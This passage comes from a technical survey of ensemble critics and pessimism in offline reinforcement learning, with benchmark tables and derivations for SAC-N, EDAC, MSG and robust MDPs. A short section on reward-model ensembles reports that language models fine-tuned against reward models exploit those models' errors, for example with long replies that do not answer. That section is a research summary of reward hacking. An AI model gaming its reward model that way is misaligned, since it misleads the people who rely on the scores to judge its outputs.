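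The minimum of two critics, which worked well online, fails on most of these datasets. Its best result is on halfcheetah-full-replay, where the coverage is broad and extra critics did not help. On walker2d-expert, SAC-N did no better than imitating the recorded actions, which scored 108.7. SAC-N's gains over CQL are largest on the random, medium and medium-replay datasets, where the recorded behaviour was mediocre.

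On the medium datasets, the distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones varied more for SAC-N than for CQL, so SAC-N did not achieve these gains by copying the data closely. With a well-chosen N, its pessimism still allowed better actions than the behaviour policy's.

SAC-N did worse with very little data. On pen-human, a robotic-hand task with only 5,000 recorded transitions from human demonstrations, it scored 9.5, while imitation scored 25.8 and CQL 35.2. On pen-cloned, which adds data from a policy that imitates the demonstrations, SAC-N scored 64.1 and CQL 27.2.

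Extra critics can also hurt when an algorithm already uses another form of pessimism. When An and colleagues added critics to CQL, its score on hopper-medium fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with a hundred. Its score also fell by 3 points on halfcheetah-medium and by 8 on walker2d-medium.

### Hundreds of critics, or larger batches

The hopper datasets needed between 200 and 500 critics. With 50 critics and no other change, SAC-N scored 7.3 on hopper-medium and 2.3 on hopper-expert, compared with 100.3 and 110.3 with 500. The multiplier rises only from 2.25 to 3.04 over that range, so making the penalty 35 per cent stronger took SAC-N from almost complete failure to expert performance. One would expect such an abrupt change if the ranking of actions flips at a particular N, as in the example above. But on hopper-medium-replay, 50 critics were enough for a score of 100.9.

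If the critics were independent, subtracting 3.04 standard deviations from a small ensemble's mean would give the same average penalty as taking the minimum of 500 critics. An and colleagues attribute the need for so many critics to a lack of independence near the data. Their second method, EDAC, tries to fix this by making the critics respond differently to small changes in the action. Because the critics run in parallel, each training step with 500 took only about twice as long as with two, while memory use rose from 1.3 to 5.1 gigabytes.

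Nikulin and colleagues instead reduced the ensemble by using larger batches. Their method, LB-SAC, keeps SAC-N's objective but computes each update from 10,000 transitions instead of 256, and it multiplies the learning rate by the square root of that ratio, or about six. LB-SAC needed at most 50 critics. It averaged 93.4 over nine locomotion datasets, compared with 92.6 for SAC-N, and scored 100.7 on hopper-medium. Training converged three to four times faster on average, but the large batches used as much memory as the 500 critics had.

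In the formula, a larger σ on unfamiliar actions offsets LB-SAC's smaller c_N. Nikulin and colleagues suspected that the same spread would develop with smaller batches, only later. To test this, they gave both methods the same number of critics on two datasets and trained SAC-N for 10 million steps instead of 1 million. SAC-N eventually reached a similar ratio between the spread on random actions and the spread on dataset actions. This supports their explanation, and it means that an N that suits one batch size and training length may be too high or too low for another.

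### Where ensemble critics stand now

Later reruns of SAC-N have been less favourable, mainly on hopper-medium, the dataset that had needed the most critics. When Jackson and colleagues reimplemented the method and trained it with five seeds, it scored 75.2 on hopper-medium, with a standard deviation of 36.0 between seeds. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) lists a third set of scores, taken from published benchmark reports, in which SAC-N scores 40.8 on the same dataset. Over the nine datasets that all three sets cover, SAC-N averages 92.7 in the original results, 86.5 in Jackson and colleagues' rerun and 83.5 in the set from *UNIQ*. EDAC scores close to 101 on hopper-medium in all three.

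The reimplementation also scored 3.2 on walker2d-expert, compared with 107.4 in the original. Different settings may explain part of such gaps, but a method that can either fail or reach expert performance is hard to use on a real task, where nobody can run the policy many times to check which it does.

Jackson and colleagues designed their main comparison to address that problem. They defined a method as an algorithm plus a range for each hyperparameter, with the same ranges used for every dataset. They trained 20 policies per method with hyperparameters drawn from these ranges, then simulated a designer who must choose one of eight of these policies to deploy after a limited number of test episodes. For SAC-N, the range was 5 to 200 critics. An and colleagues had tuned the number of critics, N, between 5 and 20 for most halfcheetah and walker2d datasets and between 100 and 1,000 for hopper,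 which this definition would count as two different methods.

The comparison covered nine datasets, including locomotion, robotic-hand, kitchen and maze tasks, and no method did well on all of them. Jackson and colleagues recommend two methods as baselines, ReBRAC and IQL. ReBRAC ranked first for at least one number of test episodes on five datasets, and IQL did so on four.

ReBRAC takes the minimum of two critics and penalizes departures from the recorded actions. IQL (implicit Q-learning) also uses the lower estimate of two critics, but it trains only on recorded actions, so it never has to estimate the value of an unfamiliar one. Both recommended baselines therefore keep the minimum in its original two-critic form and combine it with another safeguard against unfamiliar actions. On locomotion alone, large ensembles remain competitive, with reimplementations averaging 86.5 for SAC-N, 88.0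 for ReBRAC and 78.9 for IQL over the same nine datasets.

Computing time is no longer much of an objection to using many critics. The new implementation of SAC-N trained on halfcheetah-medium-expert in 7.7 minutes, while older libraries took over an hour and a half.

### Adapting the degree of pessimism

SAC-N applies the same multiplier to every state, so raising N to protect the agent in one part of the task makes it more cautious wherever the critics disagree. *UNIQ* tries to set the degree of pessimism state by state. It builds on IQL, which learns a second function, the state value V(s), from the Q-values of the actions recorded in that state. A setting called the expectile controls how V summarises those Q-values. At 0.5, V is their average. At 0.9, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as heavily as one that is too high, which moves V towards the Q-values of the best recorded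 actions.

UNIQ lowers the expectile where an ensemble of value networks disagrees, in four steps:

1. It trains several value networks from different starting weights and computes the standard deviation σ(s) of their estimates for each state.
2. On a fifth of the data, held out from training, it measures how far the average value of a state lies from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A high quantile of these errors serves as a yardstick q.
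3. It divides σ(s) by q. A ratio far above 1 moves the expectile towards its lowest permitted value, and a ratio far below 1 moves it towards the highest.
4. The target for Q uses the average value of the next state minus κσ(s′), where the designer chooses κ for each dataset.

UNIQ takes q from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that guarantees how often new errors will stay below a threshold. Upadhyay notes that the guarantee does not apply to individual states. UNIQ uses q only to put the disagreement on a comparable scale across tasks.

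An experiment with one fixed κ for all datasets shows why using the same degree of pessimism everywhere is a problem. Its scores come from one seed.

| κ | halfcheetah-medium | hopper-medium | hopper-medium-replay | walker2d-medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 |
| 0.5 | 45.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 |
| 1 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 |
| 2 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 |

Subtracting one standard deviation gave the best score on hopper-medium but sharply lowered the score on hopper-medium-replay, which has the same robot and task but different data. With one seed, differences of a few points mean little, but a fall from 58.1 to 13.7 is harder to attribute to chance.

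In the main comparison, UNIQ averaged 85.2 over nine locomotion datasets, against 81.6 for IQL, 89.7 for ReBRAC and 92.9 for EDAC. The lead over IQL is weak evidence that adapting the expectile helps. The main results average three seeds and give UNIQ 101.6 on hopper-medium-replay, but the first of those seeds scores 59.3 in the ablation experiments. If both figures were scored the same way, the other two seeds would have to average almost 123, well above expert level. The main table has a note that UNIQ's scores are "on best", which suggests that they come from the best point in each training run, and finding that point would take test runs in the simulator. Upadhyay singles out the hopper-medium-replay result as UNIQ's clearest success, but UNIQ used κ = 0 on that dataset, so it subtracted nothing to make the targets pessimistic.

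The degree of pessimism can also be chosen after training. In *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent proposes up to 1,024 candidate actions in each state and ranks them by the critics' mean minus λ standard deviations, plus a bonus for resembling recorded actions. The subtraction is needed because having more candidates makes it more likely that one of them has a badly inflated estimate. The designer can change λ without retraining the critics, but still needs a way to tell which value is right. GEM scored 54.4 on halfcheetah-medium, below the 68.2 that its comparison table lists for SAC-N, and 101.0 on halfcheetah-medium-expert, where SAC-N is listed at 99.0.

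### One worst case for each action, or one for the whole policy

In the other line of recent work, researchers keep the ensemble but question whether to take the minimum. SAC-N takes the minimum for each action separately, so the lowest estimates of two actions may come from different critics. Suppose critic 1 values actions A and B at 10 and 4, and critic 2 values them at 4 and 10. The minimum is 4 for both actions, although neither critic values both at 4. A policy that picks A or B with equal probability also gets a value of 4, although it is worth 7 according to either critic.

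In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) use the ensemble to define a set of plausible value lists, each with one value per action, and score a policy by the worst list in the set. They prove that SAC-N corresponds to a box, the set of all combinations of values between each action's lowest and highest estimates. Their method, ERSAC, replaces the box with one of two tighter sets.

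The first is the convex hull, which contains the critics' own lists and weighted averages of them. The worst case is always one of the critics, so the policy's value is the lowest average that any single critic gives it. In the example, the even mixture of A and B is worth 7. The hull is never more pessimistic than the box, and the two give the same value for a policy that always picks the same action.

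The second set is an ellipsoid around the ensemble's mean. It gives a policy the value

π·μ − Υ√(πᵀΣπ)

where μ lists the mean estimate of each action, Σ holds the variances and covariances between actions, and the radius Υ is just large enough to take in a chosen share of the critics. This is a lower confidence bound on the value of the whole policy in that state. With a share of 90 per cent, the most extreme critics fall outside the set and lose their veto. In tabular tasks this worked as well as or slightly better than covering all the critics, probably because an outlying critic could no longer make the estimate too pessimistic.

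Chenreddy and Delage compared the sets on small tasks with a few discrete actions, varying the amount of data and the risk attitude of the policy that collected it. A score of 100 corresponds to the optimal policy in RiverSwim, a simple tabular task, and to a risk-neutral reference policy in LunarLander, a simulated landing task.

| Task and amount of data | SAC-N (box) | Convex hull | Ellipsoid, 90 per cent |
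|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 transitions per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, 100 per state | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 transitions | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 10,000 | 93 | 99 | 101 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 | 98 | 100 | 104 |

Taking separate minima hurts performance most when data are scarce and the critics disagree widely. As the dataset grows, the sets shrink and their shape matters less. On the smallest LunarLander dataset, the ellipsoid scored 28 points higher than SAC-N, but the hull scored only 5 points higher, so most of the ellipsoid's gain there comes from something other than crediting mixed policies properly. The ellipsoid also doesn't always improve on SAC-N. On a machine-replacement task with 100 transitions per state, SAC-N scored 97 and the ellipsoid 95.

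Policies trained under the box also became deterministic sooner, which often made the final policy worse. This fits the example with A and B, where the box's value doesn't reflect the benefit of hedging between actions whose errors offset each other. A deterministic policy for motor torques picks a single action in each state, so it can't hedge, and the convex hull would give it the same value as SAC-N.

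## Errors that every ensemble member shares

The multiplier c_N gives the minimum's penalty in standard deviations when the critics err independently. In practice, they share part of their error. The minimum can't remove the shared part, and its penalty is smaller than c_N implies.

### What the minimum leaves in place

Each critic's estimate of an action's value can be written as

Qᵢ = Q + b + eᵢ

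where Q is the true value, b is the error that all N critics share, and eᵢ is the error of critic i alone. Because Q + b is the same for every critic, it comes out of the minimum:

minᵢ Qᵢ = Q + b + minᵢ eᵢ

The minimum estimate equals the action's true value plus the error all critics share plus the lowest individual error. The lowest individual error is usually negative, so it lowers the estimate, but by an amount that doesn't depend on the shared error. Suppose larger torques produce more speed in a running robot's training data, and every critic extends this trend to a torque that would make the robot stumble. That action's true value is 50, and the shared error is 15. With individual errors of −1, 0.5 and 2, the estimates are 64, 65.5 and 67, so the minimum is 64. A familiar action with a true value of 55 and estimates of 54, 55 and 56 has a minimum of 54. All three critics give the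 worse action a higher estimate, so its minimum is higher too.

The size of the penalty depends on how much of the error is shared. Let σ be the standard deviation of a critic's total error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two critics. The shared error then has a standard deviation of σ√ρ, and each individual error has one of σ√(1−ρ). If the errors are normally distributed, the minimum falls below Q + b by an average of

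c_N σ√(1−ρ).

The table gives this penalty for σ = 2.

| Critics N | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.18 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 4.50 | 3.18 | 1.42 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 6.07 | 4.29 | 1.92 | 0.61 |

If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.9, taking the minimum over ten critics lowers the value estimate by about 1.0, and taking it over 500 lowers it by about 1.9. Ten critics with independent errors would lower it by 3.1. It would take about a million of the correlated critics to get the same reduction.

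A designer who knew ρ could instead multiply the penalty by 1/√(1−ρ), which is about 3.2 here. This works if ρ is similar for all actions, because the critics' disagreement is then proportional to their total uncertainty. It fails for the actions that matter most, where the critics' estimates are nearly identical because they all extrapolate in the same way, so the penalty stays close to zero even after it is multiplied.

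Shared errors do more harm when the actor selects the action with the highest score, because that action's value is often one the critics overestimate together. Suppose the actor chooses among ten equally good actions using ten critics, whose errors have standard deviation σ = 2 and are independent across actions. If the errors are also independent across critics, the minimum for the selected action is on average about 1.4 below its true value. If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is about 2.0 above, and even with 500 critics it is still about 1.0 above. In these correlated cases, the minimum overestimates the selected action's value on average, even though it underestimates a typical action's value.

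### Why the estimates cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the same split into shared and individual errors for models that score text. They prove that the scores alone cannot identify the shared part, because adding any amount to the true value and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. In the example above, the estimates of 64, 65.5 and 67 fit equally well with a true value of 65 and almost no shared error, or a true value of 50 and a shared error of 15.

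More refined measures of disagreement can't detect errors that every ensemble member shares. Detecting them requires outside evidence, which an online agent gets by trying the actions that the critics evaluate. Offline, a designer can test the critics on held-out data, but only on the kinds of action that the data already cover.

Outside evidence can also mislead. Afrin and Shihab show that if the reference measurement has random errors, they affect every member's apparent error equally and look just like a shared error. Two reference measurements with unrelated errors would distinguish reference errors from shared ones, but such measurements are hard to find.

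### How EDAC makes critics disagree near the data

An and colleagues trace SAC-N's need for hundreds of critics to a particular kind of agreement. All the critics fit the same targets, so they give nearly the same value to a recorded action a. What they predict for a slightly different action depends on their gradients, meaning the direction in which each critic's estimate rises fastest as the action changes. If gᵢ is critic i's gradient scaled to length 1, and w is a direction, then after a small step of length k

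Qᵢ(s, a + kw) ≈ V + k(w·gᵢ)

where V is the common estimate for the recorded action. The critics can disagree about the new action only if their gradients differ.

Suppose two critics estimate the value of actions for a robot with two motors. Their gradients with respect to the action have unit length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, so they are about 26 degrees apart. A step of 0.5 along the line halfway between the gradients raises both estimates by 0.49 and creates no disagreement. A step of the same length at right angles to that line raises one estimate by 0.11 and lowers the other by the same amount. The minimum therefore penalises the sideways step and rewards the step that raises both estimates, although neither critic has data on either step.

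An and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose that every pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε and that the action has d dimensions. Then there is a direction in which the variance of the critics' estimates is at most

k²ε(N − 1)/(Nd).

The proof adds up the variance of the gradients over all d dimensions. The total equals 1 minus the squared length of the average gradient, and it is at most ε(N − 1)/N when the gradients are this similar. The smallest of the d variances can't exceed their average, which gives the bound. For 50 critics, three motors (d = 3), ε = 0.1 and a step of 0.5, the standard deviation of the critics' estimates in the direction of least variance is at most about 0.09. The estimates don't necessarily rise in that direction. But when the gradients nearly coincide, all the critics predict almost the same gain for a step along them, so the actor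 can follow them with little penalty.

The direct remedy would be to increase the smallest of these variances, but computing it at every training step is slow. EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) increases their total instead, which amounts to pushing the gradients apart. One update has four steps:

1. The target critics compute the same shared target as in SAC-N.
2. For each recorded action in the batch, the algorithm computes every critic's gradient with respect to the action and the cosine similarity of every pair of gradients.
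3. Each critic trains towards the target, with an extra loss term equal to η/(N − 1) times the sum of these similarities. The weight η sets how strongly the gradients repel each other, and η = 0 gives SAC-N.
4. The actor moves towards actions with a higher minimum.

In the ideal case, three critics on the two-motor robot would have gradients 120 degrees apart. Any step of 0.5 away from the recorded action would then lower at least one estimate by 0.25 or more, so no nearby action would have a higher minimum estimate than the recorded one. Training does not reach this ideal because the critics also have to fit their targets. With η = 1, EDAC scores 101.6 on hopper-medium, compared with 54.1 for imitation, so its policy improves on the recorded behaviour.

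### What the extra term gains and costs

An and colleagues varied η on the hopper datasets with 50 critics. The last column gives SAC-N's scores with the much larger ensembles they chose for it.

| Hopper dataset | 50 critics, η = 0 | 50 critics, η = 1 | 50 critics, η = 5 | SAC-N, 200 or 500 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 31.3 |
| medium | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 | 100.3 |
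| medium-replay | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 | 101.8 |
| medium-expert | 46.9 | 110.7 | 109.8 | 110.1 |
| expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 | 110.3 |
| full-replay | 105.6 | 105.4 | 106.3 | 102.9 |

On the medium and expert data, the extra term had the same effect as adding 450 critics. Since nothing else changed between the first two columns, this is good evidence that similar gradients were the problem on those datasets. At η = 1, the term made no difference on the two replay datasets, where 50 critics were already enough.

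If the weight η is too large, the policy stays close to the recorded actions, which hurts performance when those actions are poor. On medium-replay, raising η from 1 to 5 cut the score from 101.0 to 20.6. On the random data, every positive weight hurt performance, and An and colleagues set η to zero.

EDAC's main advantage over SAC-N is its smaller ensemble, since their average scores over the 18 locomotion datasets are close (85.2 for EDAC and 84.5 for SAC-N). EDAC uses 50 critics on hopper and 10 on walker2d, where SAC-N uses 20 (100 on the expert data). Both methods use 10 on halfcheetah. On hopper-medium, EDAC needs about a third of SAC-N's memory and 70 per cent of its training time.

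The scores improve more on the small pen-human dataset, where EDAC reaches 52.1 with 20 critics and SAC-N reaches 9.5 with 100. But this required a weight η of 1,000, compared with 10 on pen-cloned and at most 5 on locomotion. EDAC therefore replaces tuning N with tuning η, which is just as hard without testing policies in the environment.

Where the critics disagree also matters. An and colleagues tried a simpler term that increases the variance of the value estimates for recorded actions. On walker2d-expert, a low weight made the values grow without limit, while higher weights pushed them far too low. At the highest weight, the standard deviation was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, so the penalty hardly distinguished between them. EDAC's figures were 1.2 and 10.5, and its policy earned a return of 5,236, compared with at most 511 for the simpler term.

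EDAC increases the critics' disagreement about actions outside the dataset without adding any information about those actions. Its penalty grows with an action's distance from the data, whether the action is good or bad. A shared overestimate does no harm if it is smaller than the penalty, but the size of the penalty does not measure the shared error.

EDAC also does not correct errors in the values of recorded actions, on which the critics are supposed to agree. If a faulty sensor overstated the reward for one kind of movement, every critic would learn the inflated value. The critics also could not learn that a gait damages a joint if the damage occurred only after the recordings ended.

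### Separate networks and networks with shared parts

EDAC changes how the critics train, but designers also choose how much of the network the critics share. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compares fully separate networks with three designs from supervised learning that need less compute. The comparison uses MSG, which trains each critic on its own target and updates the actor on the ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The table gives training speed relative to a single critic.

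| Design | What the members share | Speed, 4 members | Speed, 64 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | No weights | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Batch ensemble | Weight matrices, which each member rescales in its own way | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Multi-input multi-output | Everything between the input and output layers | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Multi-head | Everything except the output layer | 0.92 | 0.88 |

With four members, the more efficient designs were competitive on the locomotion datasets, and batch ensembles did best among them. On AntMaze, the more efficient designs failed under most hyperparameter settings, with either four or 64 members.

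Separate networks scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two large-maze datasets with 64 members, and 46.8 and 58.2 with four. IQL, the best earlier method in the comparison, had published scores of 39.6 and 47.5. The results for separate networks average five random seeds per setting, while the designs that need less compute had only two, but variation between seeds is unlikely to explain why those designs failed in most settings.

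The multi-head result fits the formula for correlated errors. The heads share the layers that turn a state and an action into features, so an error in the features reaches every estimate. A 64-head network trains eight times as fast as 64 separate networks, but its heads can differ only in how they weight the same features. However, Ghasemipour and colleagues did not measure the correlation between members, and networks with shared parts may also be harder to train on these tasks.

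Even fully separate networks learn from the same data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that MSG could need an extra training term like CQL's on narrow datasets, such as those with only expert behaviour. Their explanation is that an ensemble can't predict the value of poor actions accurately if the data contain none.

### Reward models for language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model to maximise its score from a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to rate responses. The language model can then exploit the reward model's errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) took the minimum over five reward models with the same pretraining and data but different fine-tuning seeds. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Using the ensemble's minimum score to choose the best of up to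 12,500 responses gave about 30 per cent higher quality than using a single reward model, or 75 per cent higher when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. In fine-tuning, taking the minimum reduced exploitation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for departing from the original model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning seed. Different pretraining seeds worked better, and both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models, but neither eliminated exploitation. In one example, every member gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the user. In the same study, taking the minimum of the members' scores worked less well than using the mean, the median or the mean minus a standard deviation.

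Afrin and Shihab's more recent test used five reward models from three model families, so pretraining differed more widely. The ensemble was used to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, without fine-tuning the language model. Selecting by the minimum score gave a correct answer 10.8 per cent of the time and selecting by the mean 10.0 per cent, which is no clear difference. In a separate test, averaging four reward models reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. That estimate used another learned model as the reference, so some of the apparent shared error may be that model's own error.

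## Taking the minimum at each step or over whole policies

SAC-N and EDAC take the minimum inside the target, so they apply it again at every step of a plan. An alternative is to compute the plan's total return under each ensemble member and take the minimum of those totals once. This may lead to a different choice of plan, even with the same ensemble.

Suppose a route has two steps, and two models disagree about when it pays. A safe alternative is worth 6 in both models.

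| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Model B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Minimum at each step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The route is worth 10 under both models, so the minimum of the totals is 10 and an agent that uses it takes the route. The stepwise minima add up to 0, so an agent that uses them takes the safe alternative, even though it is worth less under both models.

The sum of the minima never exceeds the minimum of the sums, so taking the minimum at each step is always at least as pessimistic as taking it over the whole plan. The gap can grow with the length of the plan. Suppose each of ten models predicts a reward of 1 at nine of ten steps and 0 at the other, with the 0 at a different step for each model. The plan's total reward is 9 under every model, but the minimum at each step is 0, so the minima add up to 0.

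Whether 0 or 10 is the better estimate for the two-step route depends on how the errors at the two steps are related. If a courier knows that a parcel worth 10 is waiting at one of two stops, but not which one, a route that visits both can't be worth 0, so 10 is the better estimate. But if two customers might each pay 10, independently of each other, both could refuse, and the route would be worth 0. The stepwise minimum accounts for this possibility even though no model in the ensemble does.

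### One worst model, or a new one at every step

In a robust decision process, the designer specifies a set of possible environments, and a policy's value is its lowest expected return across that set. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) interprets this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the worst environment for it.

A set of models is rectangular if the adversary's choice for one state and action never limits its choices elsewhere. A rectangular set that contains models A and B must also contain their two mixtures, one with rewards of 0 and 0 and the other with rewards of 10 and 10. With five models and ten steps, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, almost 10 million. Taking the minimum at each step is the same as taking one minimum over all these combinations instead of over the five original models.

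In return, the agent can plan with a robust version of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max min E[r + γV(s′)], with the maximum over actions a and the minimum over the transition probabilities allowed for (s, a)

Iyengar calls rectangularity a form of independence assumption that is "not always appropriate". It causes the most trouble when the process never ends, because the adversary could make the same patch of floor slippery on one visit and dry on the next. According to Iyengar, this does little harm if the policy is stationary, meaning it treats a state the same way on every visit. But a rectangular set also ignores links between different states. Even if the real floor is equally slippery everywhere, the adversary can make it slippery where the robot needs grip and dry where it needs to slide.

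Without rectangularity, the agent can't plan backwards from the last step. Suppose that after the first step of the route the agent can also leave and collect 4 under either model. From that point, the worst case is 0 for carrying on and 4 for leaving. Over the whole plan, though, carrying on has the better worst case, because it totals 10 in both models, while leaving totals 4 in model A and 14 in model B, so the right choice at the second step depends on the first step. An agent with memory could do better still by using the first reward to identify the correct model.

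*An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that finding the best policy for a general set of environments is strongly NP-hard, even if the set is convex. With rectangular sets, each robust Bellman update shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ, so repeated updates converge. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes the difficulty of non-rectangular sets to the lack of such updates.

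*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) covers two compromises between these extremes: sets that are rectangular only from state to state, so that the uncertainty about different actions in one state can be linked, and sets that limit how many states can deviate from the expected behaviour at once. In an experiment in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), a set that linked states through common factors gave a less conservative worst-case estimate for the same policy than a set that treated states separately. But the robust policies computed from the two sets performed about equally well in the expected environment.

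Offline methods often aim for the minimum over whole models but compute the minimum at each step. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* summarises conservative methods as maximising return under the worst whole model in a set. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022), however, uses a Bellman update that draws N models for a state and action and takes the k-th lowest value among them, which is the stepwise minimum when k = 1. RAMBO, another model-based method, instead trains a model to lower the value of the current policy.

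### What pointwise pessimism costs in guarantees

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take the minimum only once, at the initial state s₀. For each policy π, they keep every candidate Q-function f that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation on the recorded transitions. They then choose

π̂ = argmax min f(s₀, π), with the maximum over policies π and the minimum over the functions kept for π.

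Each function f must satisfy the Bellman equation with its own next-step values, so it cannot combine a low value from one function with a low next-step value from another, as a stepwise minimum does.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the functions kept for some other policy give it initial values between 40 and 55. If the true Q-function is among them, that policy's true value is at most 55. The chosen policy has the highest minimum, so its minimum and its true value are both at least 40. The agent therefore loses at most 15 by not using the other policy.

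The remaining step is to show that the interval is narrow for policies that the data cover. If the candidate functions can represent the values exactly, the loss compared with a covered policy is at most of the order of

[V_max √C / (1 − γ)] × √(log(|F||Π|/δ) / n).

Here V_max is the largest possible return, n the number of transitions, and |F| and |Π| the numbers of candidate functions and policies. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. C measures how much larger the Bellman errors can be on the states and actions that the policy visits than on the data. If the policy visits some states and actions outside the data, the bound has an extra term that depends on how much the remaining functions disagree on them.

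Pointwise pessimism, which lowers the value of each state and action separately, usually needs stronger assumptions for a comparable guarantee, partly because the function class must be able to represent the values both before and after the penalty. When values are linear in d features and there are only a few actions, Xie and colleagues prove an error bound of √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with √(d²/n) in earlier work by Jin and others on a pointwise penalty. With 100 features, the pointwise method would need about 100 times as much data for the same bound. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference in performance may be smaller.

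The method with the better guarantee is hard to compute because it has to evaluate every candidate policy. Xie and colleagues also give a practical version, which improves the policy gradually against a pessimistic Q-function. Its general error bound shrinks only as n^(−1/5), where n is the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for the first method. They left benchmark tests to future work.

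### Shared and independent targets

Critic ensembles face a similar choice, since the critics can share a pessimistic target or each follow their own estimates. Ghasemipour and colleagues compare two rules. With shared targets, every critic trains towards

y = r + γ[mean Qⱼ(s′, a′) − std Qⱼ(s′, a′)],

where std is the standard deviation across the ensemble. With independent targets, critic i trains towards

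yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, a′).

In both cases, the final estimate is the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. With independent targets, this subtraction is the only source of pessimism.

Their theorem describes the two results for infinitely wide networks, whose training has an exact formula. It uses three quantities:

- C is a matrix whose entries give the change in the prediction for a next state and action when the target for a recorded state and action rises by 1.
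- δᵢ is the part of critic i's random starting values that remains at the next states and actions after training on the recorded ones.
- B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … carries a change backwards through repeated Bellman updates.

After many updates, both rules give the same average estimate and subtract different penalties from it:

- independent targets: √E[(Bδᵢ)²]
- shared targets: B√E[δᵢ²]

Independent targets propagate each critic's error through all the steps before measuring the spread, which can't be negative. Shared targets measure the spread at each step and then propagate it backwards, so the penalty can be negative if B has negative entries. A negative penalty raises the estimate above the ensemble's estimate without pessimism.

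Negative entries arise from extrapolation. If a straight line passes through two points, raising the left point lowers the line's prediction to the right of both. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the critics' estimates for a next action X have a spread of 1. The prediction for X depends, with a weight of −0.8, on the target for a transition whose next action has a spread of 5. The shared rule lowers that target by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which raises the prediction for X by 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6. Subtracting X's spread of 1 still leaves the estimate 2.6 too high. With independent targets and unrelated errors, the rule subtracts √(1² + 3.6²) ≈ 3.7.

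When all the weights are positive, shared targets instead err toward pessimism and subtract at least as much as independent ones. If the critics have a spread of 1 at each of ten steps, with errors unrelated across steps and no discounting, shared targets subtract 10 and independent targets about 3.2. If each critic's errors cancel across steps, as each model's do on the two-step route, independent targets subtract nothing.

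The theorem covers the mean minus a standard deviation, but most of it carries over to the minimum. Critics with the same targets differ only in δᵢ, so if these differences are normally distributed, the minimum at each step is c_N standard deviations below the average. Repeated updates carry this reduction backwards through the same B. The total penalty is therefore c_N times the shared penalty above, with the same sign. Ten critics would turn the excess of 2.6 in the example into about 4.0, so adding critics increases this error. With independent targets, a minimum taken at the end can't exceed the ensemble's mean.

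### How often the penalty changes sign

To see whether negative penalties occur outside hand-picked examples, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated small random tasks. They drew states and actions with 30 dimensions each from normal distributions, recorded five episodes of five steps, and used linear critics with γ = 0.5. They excluded runs in which the updates might diverge. Of the 1,000 runs, 221 passed this filter and had an optimistic estimate for at least one next state and action. This shows that the problem arises easily, but the tasks had no structure, and a run counted if just one of its 25 estimates was optimistic.

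Shared targets did better in a second test. In a one-dimensional task, a policy always moved right towards a reward, and the data had a gap in the middle. The estimates should be uncertain in the gap and to its left, because the policy still has to cross it from there, but not to its right. Independent targets gave this pattern. Ghasemipour and colleagues report that shared targets, using either the ensemble's minimum or its mean minus two standard deviations, also seemed to approximate the lower bound well.

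### MSG and the AntMaze tasks

MSG, by Ghasemipour and colleagues, uses independent targets and subtracts four or eight standard deviations from the ensemble's mean. Taking the minimum of 64 critics would subtract only about 2.3. The table compares MSG's AntMaze scores with a benchmark from *CORL*, in which Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) reran ten offline methods with four seeds each. The last three columns come from that benchmark.

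| AntMaze dataset | MSG, 64 critics | IQL, as published | SAC-N and EDAC | IQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 97.8 | 87.5 | 0 | 77.0 | 97.8 |
| umaze-diverse | 81.8 | 62.2 | 0 | 54.3 | 83.5 |
| medium-play | 89.6 | 71.2 | 0 | 65.8 | 89.5 |
| medium-diverse | 88.6 | 70.0 | 0 | 73.8 | 83.5 |
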